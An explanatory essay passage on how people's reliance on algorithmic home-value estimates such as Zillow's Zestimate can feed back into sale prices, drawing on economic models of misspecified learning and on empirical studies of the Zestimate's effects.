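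More private evidence does not necessarily help. Eyster and Rabin describe three people who take turns forever and get fresh evidence each time. Each could learn the truth by ignoring the other two, yet all three may become certain of the wrong answer.

It is less clear how well this describes real people. Eyster and Rabin cite a review of 13 sets of experimental data in which people followed their predecessors too little, much like the participants who underweighted a partner's draws from an urn. They reply that people can give their predecessors too little weight overall and still give the earliest ones far too much weight relative to the rest. Rational people wouldn't follow a crowd very far either, because earlier imitation makes the crowd's behavior highly redundant as evidence, as Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) explain.

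The homeowner's mistake is slightly different. In Eyster and Rabin's model, a naive person who knows that everyone has seen the same public signal does not count it again each time someone acts on it. The homeowner may know that her neighbors use the website, but she reads the accuracy figure without considering how their use of the website affected it.

### The best fit within a wrong model

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, provide a framework that covers both mistakes. Each person considers a set of possible explanations for what she observes, and the true one may not be among them. Behavior is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

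- Each person does what is best for her given her belief.
- Her belief includes only the explanations that, among those she considers, best fit the observations that people's behavior produces.

A Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, requires correct beliefs instead of best-fitting ones.

Esponda and Pouzo measure an explanation's fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, under the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio between an observation's true probability and the probability the explanation gives it. The divergence is zero when the explanation gives every observation its true probability. When someone follows Bayes' rule to compare two explanations, each observation shifts the log odds toward the better one by, on average, the difference between their divergences.

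One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticizes a student's first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are unrelated, and her comments have no effect. Students who do badly at first tend to do better the second time, because most performances are better than a bad one. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, so she criticizes more.

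If misrepresenting a performance lowers the instructor's payoff by twice the performance's distance from the average, Esponda and Pouzo's formulas imply that she ends up criticizing about 81 percent of performances, including many that are above average. The students she criticizes improve by 0.33 standard deviations on average, and those she praises get worse by 1.43. She measures both changes correctly but misunderstands their cause.

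The reliance loop has the same structure. The homeowner believes that sale prices reveal true values, so she takes the published figure for the variance of z − v. It is actually the variance of z − p, where p is the sale price. Let V be the variance of the gaps between estimates and prices, and S the variance she attributes to the website's errors. If errors are normal, the divergence is

½[V/S − 1 − ln(V/S)]

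The divergence is zero when S equals V. If the gaps are typically $10,000 and she first considers $20,000 equally plausible, the divergence of the $20,000 explanation is 0.32. After 50 sales, the evidence will typically favor $10,000 by about eight million to one. The reported error is therefore her best-fitting belief, and the precision weight is her best response to it. In this sense, every fixed point of the loop is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, although Esponda and Pouzo prove their theorems for a finite number of possible observations and full reliance is a limiting case.

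The published data fit her belief perfectly at every fixed point. At full reliance, each house sells for exactly its estimate, as someone who thinks the website never errs would expect. Further sales only make her more confident.

Esponda and Pouzo show that when a wrong model can reproduce everything people observe, the equilibrium is self-confirming. People are right about what happens but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. At full reliance, nobody prices a house from her own information, so nobody finds out what a house priced that way would have sold for. Esponda and Pouzo usually assume that people at least observe their own payoffs. But if the homeowner's aim is to know the true value, she doesn't observe even her own payoff, because she never learns that value.

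A wrong model can also be harmless. Suppose someone with an income of $100,000 pays an average tax of 20 percent, but 40 percent on the last dollar. If she thinks the average rate applies to every dollar, she works too much. If she wrongly thinks tax rises in a straight line with income, but fits the line to her own tax bills, she correctly estimates the 40 percent rate on her last dollar and works the amount that is best for her.

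### Stability when people adjust gradually

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behavior settles, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but this does not determine which one people reach. The earlier analysis of the loop assumed that everyone adjusts fully in every round. The economists George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja use a test called expectational stability, in which beliefs move gradually toward the values that the resulting outcomes would justify. For the reliance loop, this means

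dα/dt = F(α) − α

where F(α) is the precision weight that people would choose given the error reported at a reliance of α. Near a fixed point, a small disturbance changes at a rate of F′ − 1 times its size, where F′ is the slope of F. The disturbance therefore dies out if the slope is below 1. Round-by-round adjustment requires a slope between −1 and 1. Because F never slopes downward, both tests classify the fixed points in the same way.

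Under gradual adjustment with the $25,000 algorithm, a disturbance at a reliance of 0.2, where the slope is 0.4, shrinks at a rate of 60 percent per unit of time. A disturbance at 0.8, where the slope is 1.6, grows at the same rate. Large disturbances also lead to the same result under both kinds of adjustment, because neither lets reliance jump over a fixed point.

The tests can give different results when a higher prediction lowers the outcome. Suppose the doctors in the earlier hospital example prevent 1.2 points of risk, instead of half a point, for every point a score predicts. A score of 40 percent leads to no admissions, and a score of zero leads to an admission rate of 40 percent. If the hospital adopts each new score in full, the scores alternate between these values forever. If it moves only a tenth of the way toward each new score, they settle near 18 percent.

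The tests can also disagree when a retrained algorithm accumulates shared errors, because the reported error then depends on past reliance too.

### How wrong does the model have to be?

Economists have found that small mistakes in a learner's model can have small or very large effects. Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser (2021) find that people choosing among a limited number of possible answers still learn the truth if everyone's model is close enough to correct. Larger mistakes can make them certain of a wrong answer, keep their beliefs from settling, or leave groups with different models in permanent disagreement.

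Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii (2020) find a more worrying result when the unknown quantity can take any value in a range. In their model, people learn by watching others but are slightly wrong about others' tastes. Even a tiny mistake can make everyone certain of the same value, whatever the truth is, because the same misreading affects every observation and accumulates instead of averaging out.

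The housing loop has some of both features. In the following extension of Malik and Manzoor's model, which ignores luck in individual sales, people know that others use the estimate but think that others' reliance is only a fraction c of what it really is. They divide the reported error by (1 − cα)² to correct it, so their reliance in the next round is

1 / [1 + A(1 − α)² / (1 − cα)²]

When c is 0, the loop is the original one. When c is 1, people recover the true error and use the best weight. For c between 0 and 1, a low fixed point exists if the starting error ratio A is at least 4(1 − c).

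| Fraction of others' reliance that people allow for (c) | An algorithm tips the market if its typical error before launch is below | Where reliance settles with the $17,300 algorithm | Reliance above which it rises to 1 with that algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | 1 | Any |
| 0.5 | $14,100 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | $10,000 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | $6,300 | 0.26 | 0.996 |
| 1 | Never | 0.25 | None |

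A small mistake has a small effect if reliance starts low. People who allow for half of others' reliance avoid most of the harm, and those who allow for three quarters can tip only toward an algorithm more accurate than they are. But full reliance remains a stable fixed point for any c below 1. A market already at full reliance will stay there even if people's correction is nearly right, because correcting a reported error of zero still gives zero.

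Errors can also grow without anyone misjudging a source's accuracy. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models an AI system that adds errors to what people tell one another and then retrains on the result. Errors die out only if a single amplification factor is below 1. If people correct 20 percent of errors and get 30 percent of their information from AI, the paper's equations imply that errors die out when social networks magnify what people pass on 1.3 times, but grow when they magnify it 1.4 times. In the housing loop, an individual error cannot grow this way because each person's weights add up to one.

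### When the true value keeps changing

Misreading others also affects how much weight people put on their own information when the quantity they are estimating changes. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2019), in *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, model people who see a fresh private signal and other people's estimates from the previous round. Let τ be the precision of the private signal, and measure variances in units of the variance of the change in true value each round. In a large group whose members have equally precise signals and all see one another's estimates, the weights on the private signal are

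- naive: τ / (τ + 1)
- Bayesian: τ / [τ + 1/(1 + ρ²C)]

C is the covariance between two people's errors, and ρ is the fraction of the old value that carries over into the next round.

The most anyone can learn from others is last round's value, which is out of date by one round's change. Everyone relied partly on the same earlier opinions, so their estimates share some outdated information. Naive learners treat these estimates as independent and therefore think that averaging many of them reveals last round's value almost exactly. Bayesian learners allow for the shared error through the term ρ²C, so they trust the group less and put more weight on their own signals.

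Suppose the value typically changes by $10,000 each round, ρ is 0.9, and private signals have a typical error of $14,100. The naive weight on the private signal is 0.33, and the Bayesian weight is 0.41. Naive people have a typical error of about $9,600, compared with $9,100 for Bayesian people and $8,200 for someone who knew last round's value. The naive error is only modestly larger than the Bayesian one, partly because the naive weight is fixed. It does not keep falling as the group's shared error grows, so nothing like the reliance spiral occurs.

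Bayesian learners can do much better if some people have more precise signals than others. Suppose one group's average estimate is 60 percent current value and 40 percent old shared opinion, while another's is 30 percent current value and 70 percent old opinion. Someone who knows these shares can take seven times the first average, subtract four times the second and divide by three, which leaves only the current value. Subtracting the second average means moving away from that group's opinion. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that people who only ever move toward others cannot learn last round's value precisely, however many others they observe.

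### Would anyone notice the mistake?

The strongest objection to these models is that evidence from outside the loop would eventually expose the error. A seller might find no buyer at the website's price, or an appraiser might disagree with it. Malik and Manzoor expect loss of trust after failed sales, expert opinion, and updates to the algorithm to break an overconfident loop. They think an expert who compared supply and demand across neighborhoods should be able to spot houses that stay 5 percent overpriced for one to three years. But they also cite research finding that managers who worked with bundled home loans did not see the American housing bubble growing in 2004–06. Errors that raise prices in some neighborhoods and lower them in others could be even harder to see.

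A failed sale is weaker evidence against the website than it seems. If buyers also rely fully on the website, they will pay its price even when it is too high, so a sale fails only if some buyers have kept their own opinions or run out of money. The seller may also attribute the failure to bad luck. And a house that doesn't sell has no sale price, so it never lowers the website's accuracy figure. Esponda and Pouzo analyze a similar problem, in which a buyer learns what an object is worth only if the seller accepts her offer, so her completed purchases give her a misleading sample.

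Bayes' rule alone does not make people abandon a wrong model either. It moves them toward the best explanation they consider, even if that explanation fits badly, and never toward one they have ruled out. To notice the mistake, the homeowner would have to ask whether her model fits at all. Prompts can help, as they did in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, but someone who trusts the accuracy figure has little reason to look for evidence against it.

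Independent appraisals would provide such evidence, as would owners' valuations collected before the owners saw the website. If the appraisers are also typically off by $10,000, their figures will typically differ from those of the $17,300 algorithm by the same $19,600. If the homeowner knows how accurate the appraisers are, six or seven appraisals of different houses will typically favor the truth over the hypothesis that the website is perfect by about 100 to 1.

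If she does not know, she can explain the same gaps by concluding that the appraisers are typically off by $19,600. She could find out whether they are by getting two independent appraisals of each house. The two would typically differ by about $14,100 if appraisers are off by $10,000, and by about $27,700 if they are off by $19,600. This works only if the appraisers do not base their figures on recent sales nearby, because those prices may contain the website's errors too.

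## Evidence from Zillow's home value estimates

The reliance loop works only if estimates affect sale prices, sale prices affect later estimates, and people rely more on the estimates when the platform reports a smaller error. Researchers have measured the first two links for the Zestimate, but there is much less evidence on the third.

### How much sale prices follow the estimates

Sale records alone cannot show whether people rely on Zillow's estimates, so Malik and Manzoor used the accidental errors that came to light when Zillow updated its algorithm. Zillow sometimes recalculates past estimates after an update. Its page for one Boston home put the value on January 1, 2020 at $122,000. After an update in February, the page gave $148,000 for the same date, about a fifth more than anyone who looked in January had seen.

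The researchers followed more than 750,000 homes in the counties that contain Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, using 25 snapshots of Zillow's pages from February 2019 to March 2020. They compared homes whose estimate at listing was more than 1 percent above the recalculated estimate with homes whose estimate at listing was more than 1 percent below it. They matched the two groups on the recalculated estimate and on features such as floor area and age, so the homes should have been worth about the same.

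In the 2,414 matched sales, the estimates were on average 7.1 percent too high in one group and 7.1 percent too low in the other, a gap of 14.2 percentage points. Sale prices differed by 2.2 percent between the groups. Dividing 2.2 by 14.2 gives a reliance of about 0.15, so raising an estimate by $10,000 would raise the expected sale price by about $1,500. The standard error implies a 95 percent range for reliance of about 0.07 to 0.24.

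Reliance seemed to be higher for cheaper homes. On Malik and Manzoor's fitted line, it is about 0.5 for a $50,000 home and 0.1 for a $500,000 one, perhaps because small homes are more standardized. But the average estimate in the sample was about $433,000, so $50,000 is near the edge of the data. The line also implies negative reliance for homes above roughly $800,000.

The figure of 0.15 could be too high because the recalculated estimate isn't the true value. If the old estimate contains information that the new one lacks, a home with a higher old estimate is probably worth slightly more than the new one suggests, and it would sell for more even if nobody had seen either figure. The comparison then combines the weight people gave the old estimate with the weight it should get as a forecast. If the forecast weight is 0.05, reliance is only about 0.11, and if it is 0.15, people may not have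 relied on the old estimate at all. This bias disappears if the new algorithm fully uses the information in the old estimate.

Other problems could make the figure too low. The June 2019 update was the first to use list prices directly, according to Zillow's *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm*. If some recalculated estimates include list prices that sellers set after seeing the old estimates, matching on the recalculated estimates removes part of the effect that Malik and Manzoor wanted to measure. Buyers may also have seen a different Zestimate, because it changes once a home is listed. It would be worse if the recalculated estimates included the eventual sale prices, but Zillow says it never lets later information influence a historical estimate.

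### A larger response in list prices

Fu and colleagues studied the same three cities over an overlapping period, so their work is not an independent replication, but their method is different. They collected data on about 800,000 homes roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021, and used algorithm updates in April, June and October 2019.

Suppose an update to the algorithm increases how much a second bathroom adds to its estimates. Estimates for homes with two bathrooms then jump overnight, but buyers' tastes presumably don't. Fu and colleagues therefore used only the part of each estimate that they could predict from a home's features and whether an update had happened yet. They found that a 1 percent higher estimate before listing raised the list price by 0.73 percent. Among homes listed within about a month of an update, the effect was 0.58 percent.

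In 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, a 1 percent higher estimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.08 percent among homes with the same list price. This result is less secure because, without the June update, the effect falls to 0.05 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Neither number is reliance (α) as the model defines it. The first describes sellers' asking prices, and the second leaves out any influence the estimate already had through the list price. In the same sales, a 1 percent higher list price went with a 0.94 percent higher sale price. If list prices caused that whole difference, a 1 percent higher estimate would raise the sale price by about 0.69 percent through the list price alone. That is probably an overestimate, because sellers with higher asking prices often have better homes.

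The two studies also give different results for list prices. Malik and Manzoor found a gap of only 1.4 percent between their two groups, or about 0.10 percent for each 1 percent in the estimate, but their matching may have removed much of the effect, as explained above. Fu and colleagues predicted estimates from dozens of features and three updates. With so many predictors, this kind of method can be biased toward the ordinary association between estimates and list prices, which is 0.64 and partly reflects facts about the house that Zillow and the seller both know. The reliance figure of 0.15 is therefore rough, and the true one could be several times as large.

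Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, examined 120,482 sales from 2017 to 2019. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, Zestimates raised sale prices, and people relied on them more when other information was harder to process, as precision weighting would predict.

### How much the estimates follow sale prices

For the second link, Malik and Manzoor studied 1,346 homes in three zip codes in and around Pittsburgh. Zillow's page for each home showed four or five comparable sales, usually from the past year, within two kilometers, and of homes with between half and double the floor area. A new sale can fall just inside these limits for one house and just outside them for a similar house next door. Comparing such pairs shows how the estimate responds to the comparable sales.

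| Average rise in comparable sale prices | Rise in the estimate | Response to a 1% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.83% |
| 6.7% | 4.4% | 0.66% |
| 11.5% | 8.6% | 0.75% |

These responses are surprisingly large for a change in one displayed sale. Fu and colleagues note that Zillow may use hundreds of comparable homes to value a property but shows only the most relevant few. When a new sale appears on the page, other data behind the estimate may therefore have changed too. If so, the table overstates the influence of one sale, though it may still fairly show what happens when all prices in an area rise together.

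### Do errors fade?

Multiplying the effect of estimates on prices by the effect of prices on later estimates gives the share of an error that remains after one round. Suppose every estimate in a city is 1 percent too high. With a reliance of 0.15, prices rise by 0.15 percent, and the next estimates are about 0.10 to 0.12 percent too high. After a second round, only about 0.01 percent remains. With a reliance of 0.5, between 0.33 and 0.42 percent would remain after one round, and the error would still disappear fairly quickly.

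Fu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by simulating 10,000 comparable homes that normally list for 102 and sell for 100. After 20 weeks without a disturbance, they raised the estimates by 20 on average. List prices rose more than sale prices, but both returned to normal after about 60 weeks. When they disturbed one week's sale prices instead, the market recovered in about 20 weeks.

They point out that every measured effect is smaller than one and that the algorithm averages many prices, which lets high and low mistakes cancel out. Zillow also seems to hide some estimates that are far from the list price, and in another simulation doing so made list prices recover faster.

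In the simulation, a higher list price raises the sale price only by raising the Zestimate, so an initial error of 1 percent moves the sale price by about 0.11 percent. List prices could plausibly also affect sale prices directly. If they did so at the rate of 0.94 from the sales data, the total effect on the sale price would be about 0.8 percent. Errors would then last much longer, but they would still fade.

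Fu and colleagues tested this in a real market using the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They looked at homes listed in the month before the United States declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020, that buyers agreed to purchase afterward. Relative to their list prices, these homes sold for unusually high prices in some zip codes and unusually low prices in others. If the loop preserves disturbances, homes listed later in the first group of zip codes should have kept selling for more.

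The difference in sale prices was about 5 percent for homes listed in May and June, 3 percent for July and August, and 2 percent for September and October. By November and December it had reversed. This pattern fits a disturbance that fades, but each figure has a margin of error of roughly four to six percentage points, so a small lasting effect is still possible. The test also can't show whether the Zestimate carried the disturbance.

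### Fading errors and growing reliance

These results do not contradict Malik and Manzoor, who are concerned with growing reliance rather than lasting mistakes about individual homes. The simulation can't test for growing reliance because it keeps people's responses to the estimate fixed at 0.73 and 0.08. If reliance rose from 0.15 to 0.6 over several years, each mistake would still shrink from round to round, only more slowly, so checking only whether mistakes disappear would not reveal the rise.

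To test whether reliance grows, researchers would have to measure it repeatedly and compare each measurement with the accuracy the platform reported at the time. Malik and Manzoor state that reliance varies with the width of the price range on a home's page, which would be evidence for the missing third link. But the estimates they report show only how reliance varies with a home's size and value.

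A single measurement can still indicate how close the market is to tipping, but only under strong assumptions. The calculation here assumes that reliance has settled and that people weight the estimate fully by its reported precision. At a fixed point below 1, α(1 − α) = 1/A, which gives the starting error ratio (A) from the measured reliance (α). The table applies this calculation to Malik and Manzoor's figures. Its last column instead assumes that people count only 0.3 of the reported precision, roughly like the radiologists described earlier.

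| Reliance | A with full precision weighting | A if people count 0.3 of the precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.15 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

With full weighting, a reliance of 0.15 implies that before anyone used the Zestimate, its typical error would have been about 2.8 times people's own typical error. The market would be far from tipping, because the Zestimate's error would have to fall by more than a quarter before the low fixed point disappeared. Cheap homes with a reliance of 0.5 would be at the threshold for tipping.

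In the last column, by contrast, people who underweight the estimate can settle at 0.15 even with an algorithm that would tip a market where everyone weighted it by its full precision, so the market could tip if their reluctance faded. Malik and Manzoor cite older surveys in which homeowners misjudged the value of their own homes by between 5 and 16 percent. Zillow's published errors are of similar size, so it seems doubtful that people are nearly three times as accurate as the Zestimate. Underweighting seems a more likely explanation for low reliance, although agents and neighbors also add to what a seller knows.

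### Zillow's published error rates

*How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* (Firks, 2026), a guide by an Illinois estate agent, reports that Zillow's median errors in August 2026 were about 1.8 percent for listed homes and 7.2 percent for others. These are close to the 1.9 and 6.9 percent that Fu and colleagues recorded in March 2022.

The error for listed homes is low mainly because the algorithm uses the asking price. Zillow (2019) reported an error below 2 percent for listed homes when it announced list prices and time on the market as inputs. The company's regional figures from July 2025 also suggest how much listing data matter.

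| Metropolitan area | Median error, unlisted homes | Median error, listed homes |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 6.20% | 1.83% |
| Boston | 6.74% | 2.45% |
| Pittsburgh | 11.37% | 2.39% |

Without listing data, the algorithm is much less accurate in Pittsburgh than in Boston, but adding that data makes it about equally accurate in both cities. In Malik and Manzoor's data, 55 percent of homes sold within 1 percent of their list price, so copying the list price would have given a median error below 1 percent.

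Timing lowers Zillow's reported error further. Firks explains that Zillow scores the last estimate it showed before buyer and seller reached a deal. The Sacramento Appraisal Blog gives the example of a home with a list price and a Zestimate of $380,000 that sells for $350,000 after several price cuts. The first estimate was about 9 percent too high, but if the Zestimate follows the cuts, the last one is close to the sale price and Zillow records a small error.

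Part of this accuracy is real, because sellers know things about their homes that Zillow doesn't. Zillow compared nearly two million sales in 2016 and found that the initial list price was above the sale price in 68 percent of cases, while the Zestimate at listing was above it in 42 percent. Because the two figures have such different errors, they are worth combining. But a buyer can already see the list price, so an estimate that incorporates it adds less information than its 1.8 percent error suggests. A seller deciding what to ask should use the error for unlisted homes, because her home isn't listed yet.

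The error for unlisted homes also allows a rough check on the reliance loop. Zillow switched to a new neural network in June 2021, and Inman's *Zillow claims Zestimate now more accurate thanks to tech update* (2021) reported that the median error for unlisted homes fell by one percentage point to 6.9 percent. If reliance was 0.15 before the update and people weighted the estimate fully by its precision, this improvement should have raised reliance to about 0.21 and lowered the reported error further, to about 6.4 percent. Instead, the error was 7.0 percent in 2025 and 7.2 percent in 2026. Either reliance did not respond as predicted, or homes became harder to value and hid the effect. If the market were moving toward full reliance, the reported error would keep shrinking, and the published figures show no sign of that.

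Malik and Manzoor see a hint of overconfidence in the same update. In their data, the average error fell from 4.36 percent in the three months before it to 3.41 percent in the three months after, and the 95th percentile of error fell from 23.4 to 16.4 percent. Yet the price ranges on Zillow's pages widened from 22.7 to 24.7 percent of the estimate. More accurate estimates should have narrower ranges, so Zillow may have been correcting ranges that were too narrow.

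This evidence is only suggestive, as Malik and Manzoor acknowledge. The new system may have calculated ranges differently, and the housing market was changing quickly in 2021. The evidence also doesn't match their theory, in which the reported error still correctly describes the distance to sale prices. Ranges that are too narrow for actual sale prices suggest an ordinary fault in calculating them, which could occur even if nobody used the estimates.

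### Who gains from the estimates

People may be better off with the Zestimate even if they rely on it imperfectly. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (Runshan Fu, Yan Huang and three co-authors, *Marketing Science*, 2025) estimated the Zestimate's effects with a model of how buyers and sellers behave under uncertainty. The study used more than 4,000 properties listed in 140 Pittsburgh neighborhoods between February and October 2019, according to Miller's summary from Carnegie Mellon University, *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market*.

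On average, the Zestimate raised sellers' profits by 4.2 percent and buyers' surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, by 5.4 percent. Sellers who are less uncertain about their home's value can wait for a buyer who really likes it.

| Neighborhoods | Gain in sellers' profit | Gain in buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | nearly 5% | 8.3% |
| Middle | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Rich | 4% | 6% |

Poor neighborhoods gained the most, even though Zestimates are less accurate there, because people there were less certain to begin with about what homes were worth. The model leaves out bidding wars and assumes that buyers consider one home at a time.

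Miller describes the Zestimate in this model as an unbiased signal of a property's value, so the model measures the benefit of an extra source of information and leaves out the reliance loop. A positive average effect is unsurprising under that assumption. The study mainly contributes estimates of how large the gains are and who gets them.

The reliance loop would complicate the result for poor neighborhoods. Greater uncertainty about home values makes an estimate more useful, but it also lowers A and brings the market closer to tipping. Less accurate Zestimates raise A and move the market further from tipping. Malik and Manzoor find higher reliance for cheap homes, which suggests that the effect of uncertainty may be stronger, though that figure comes from the least reliable end of their data.
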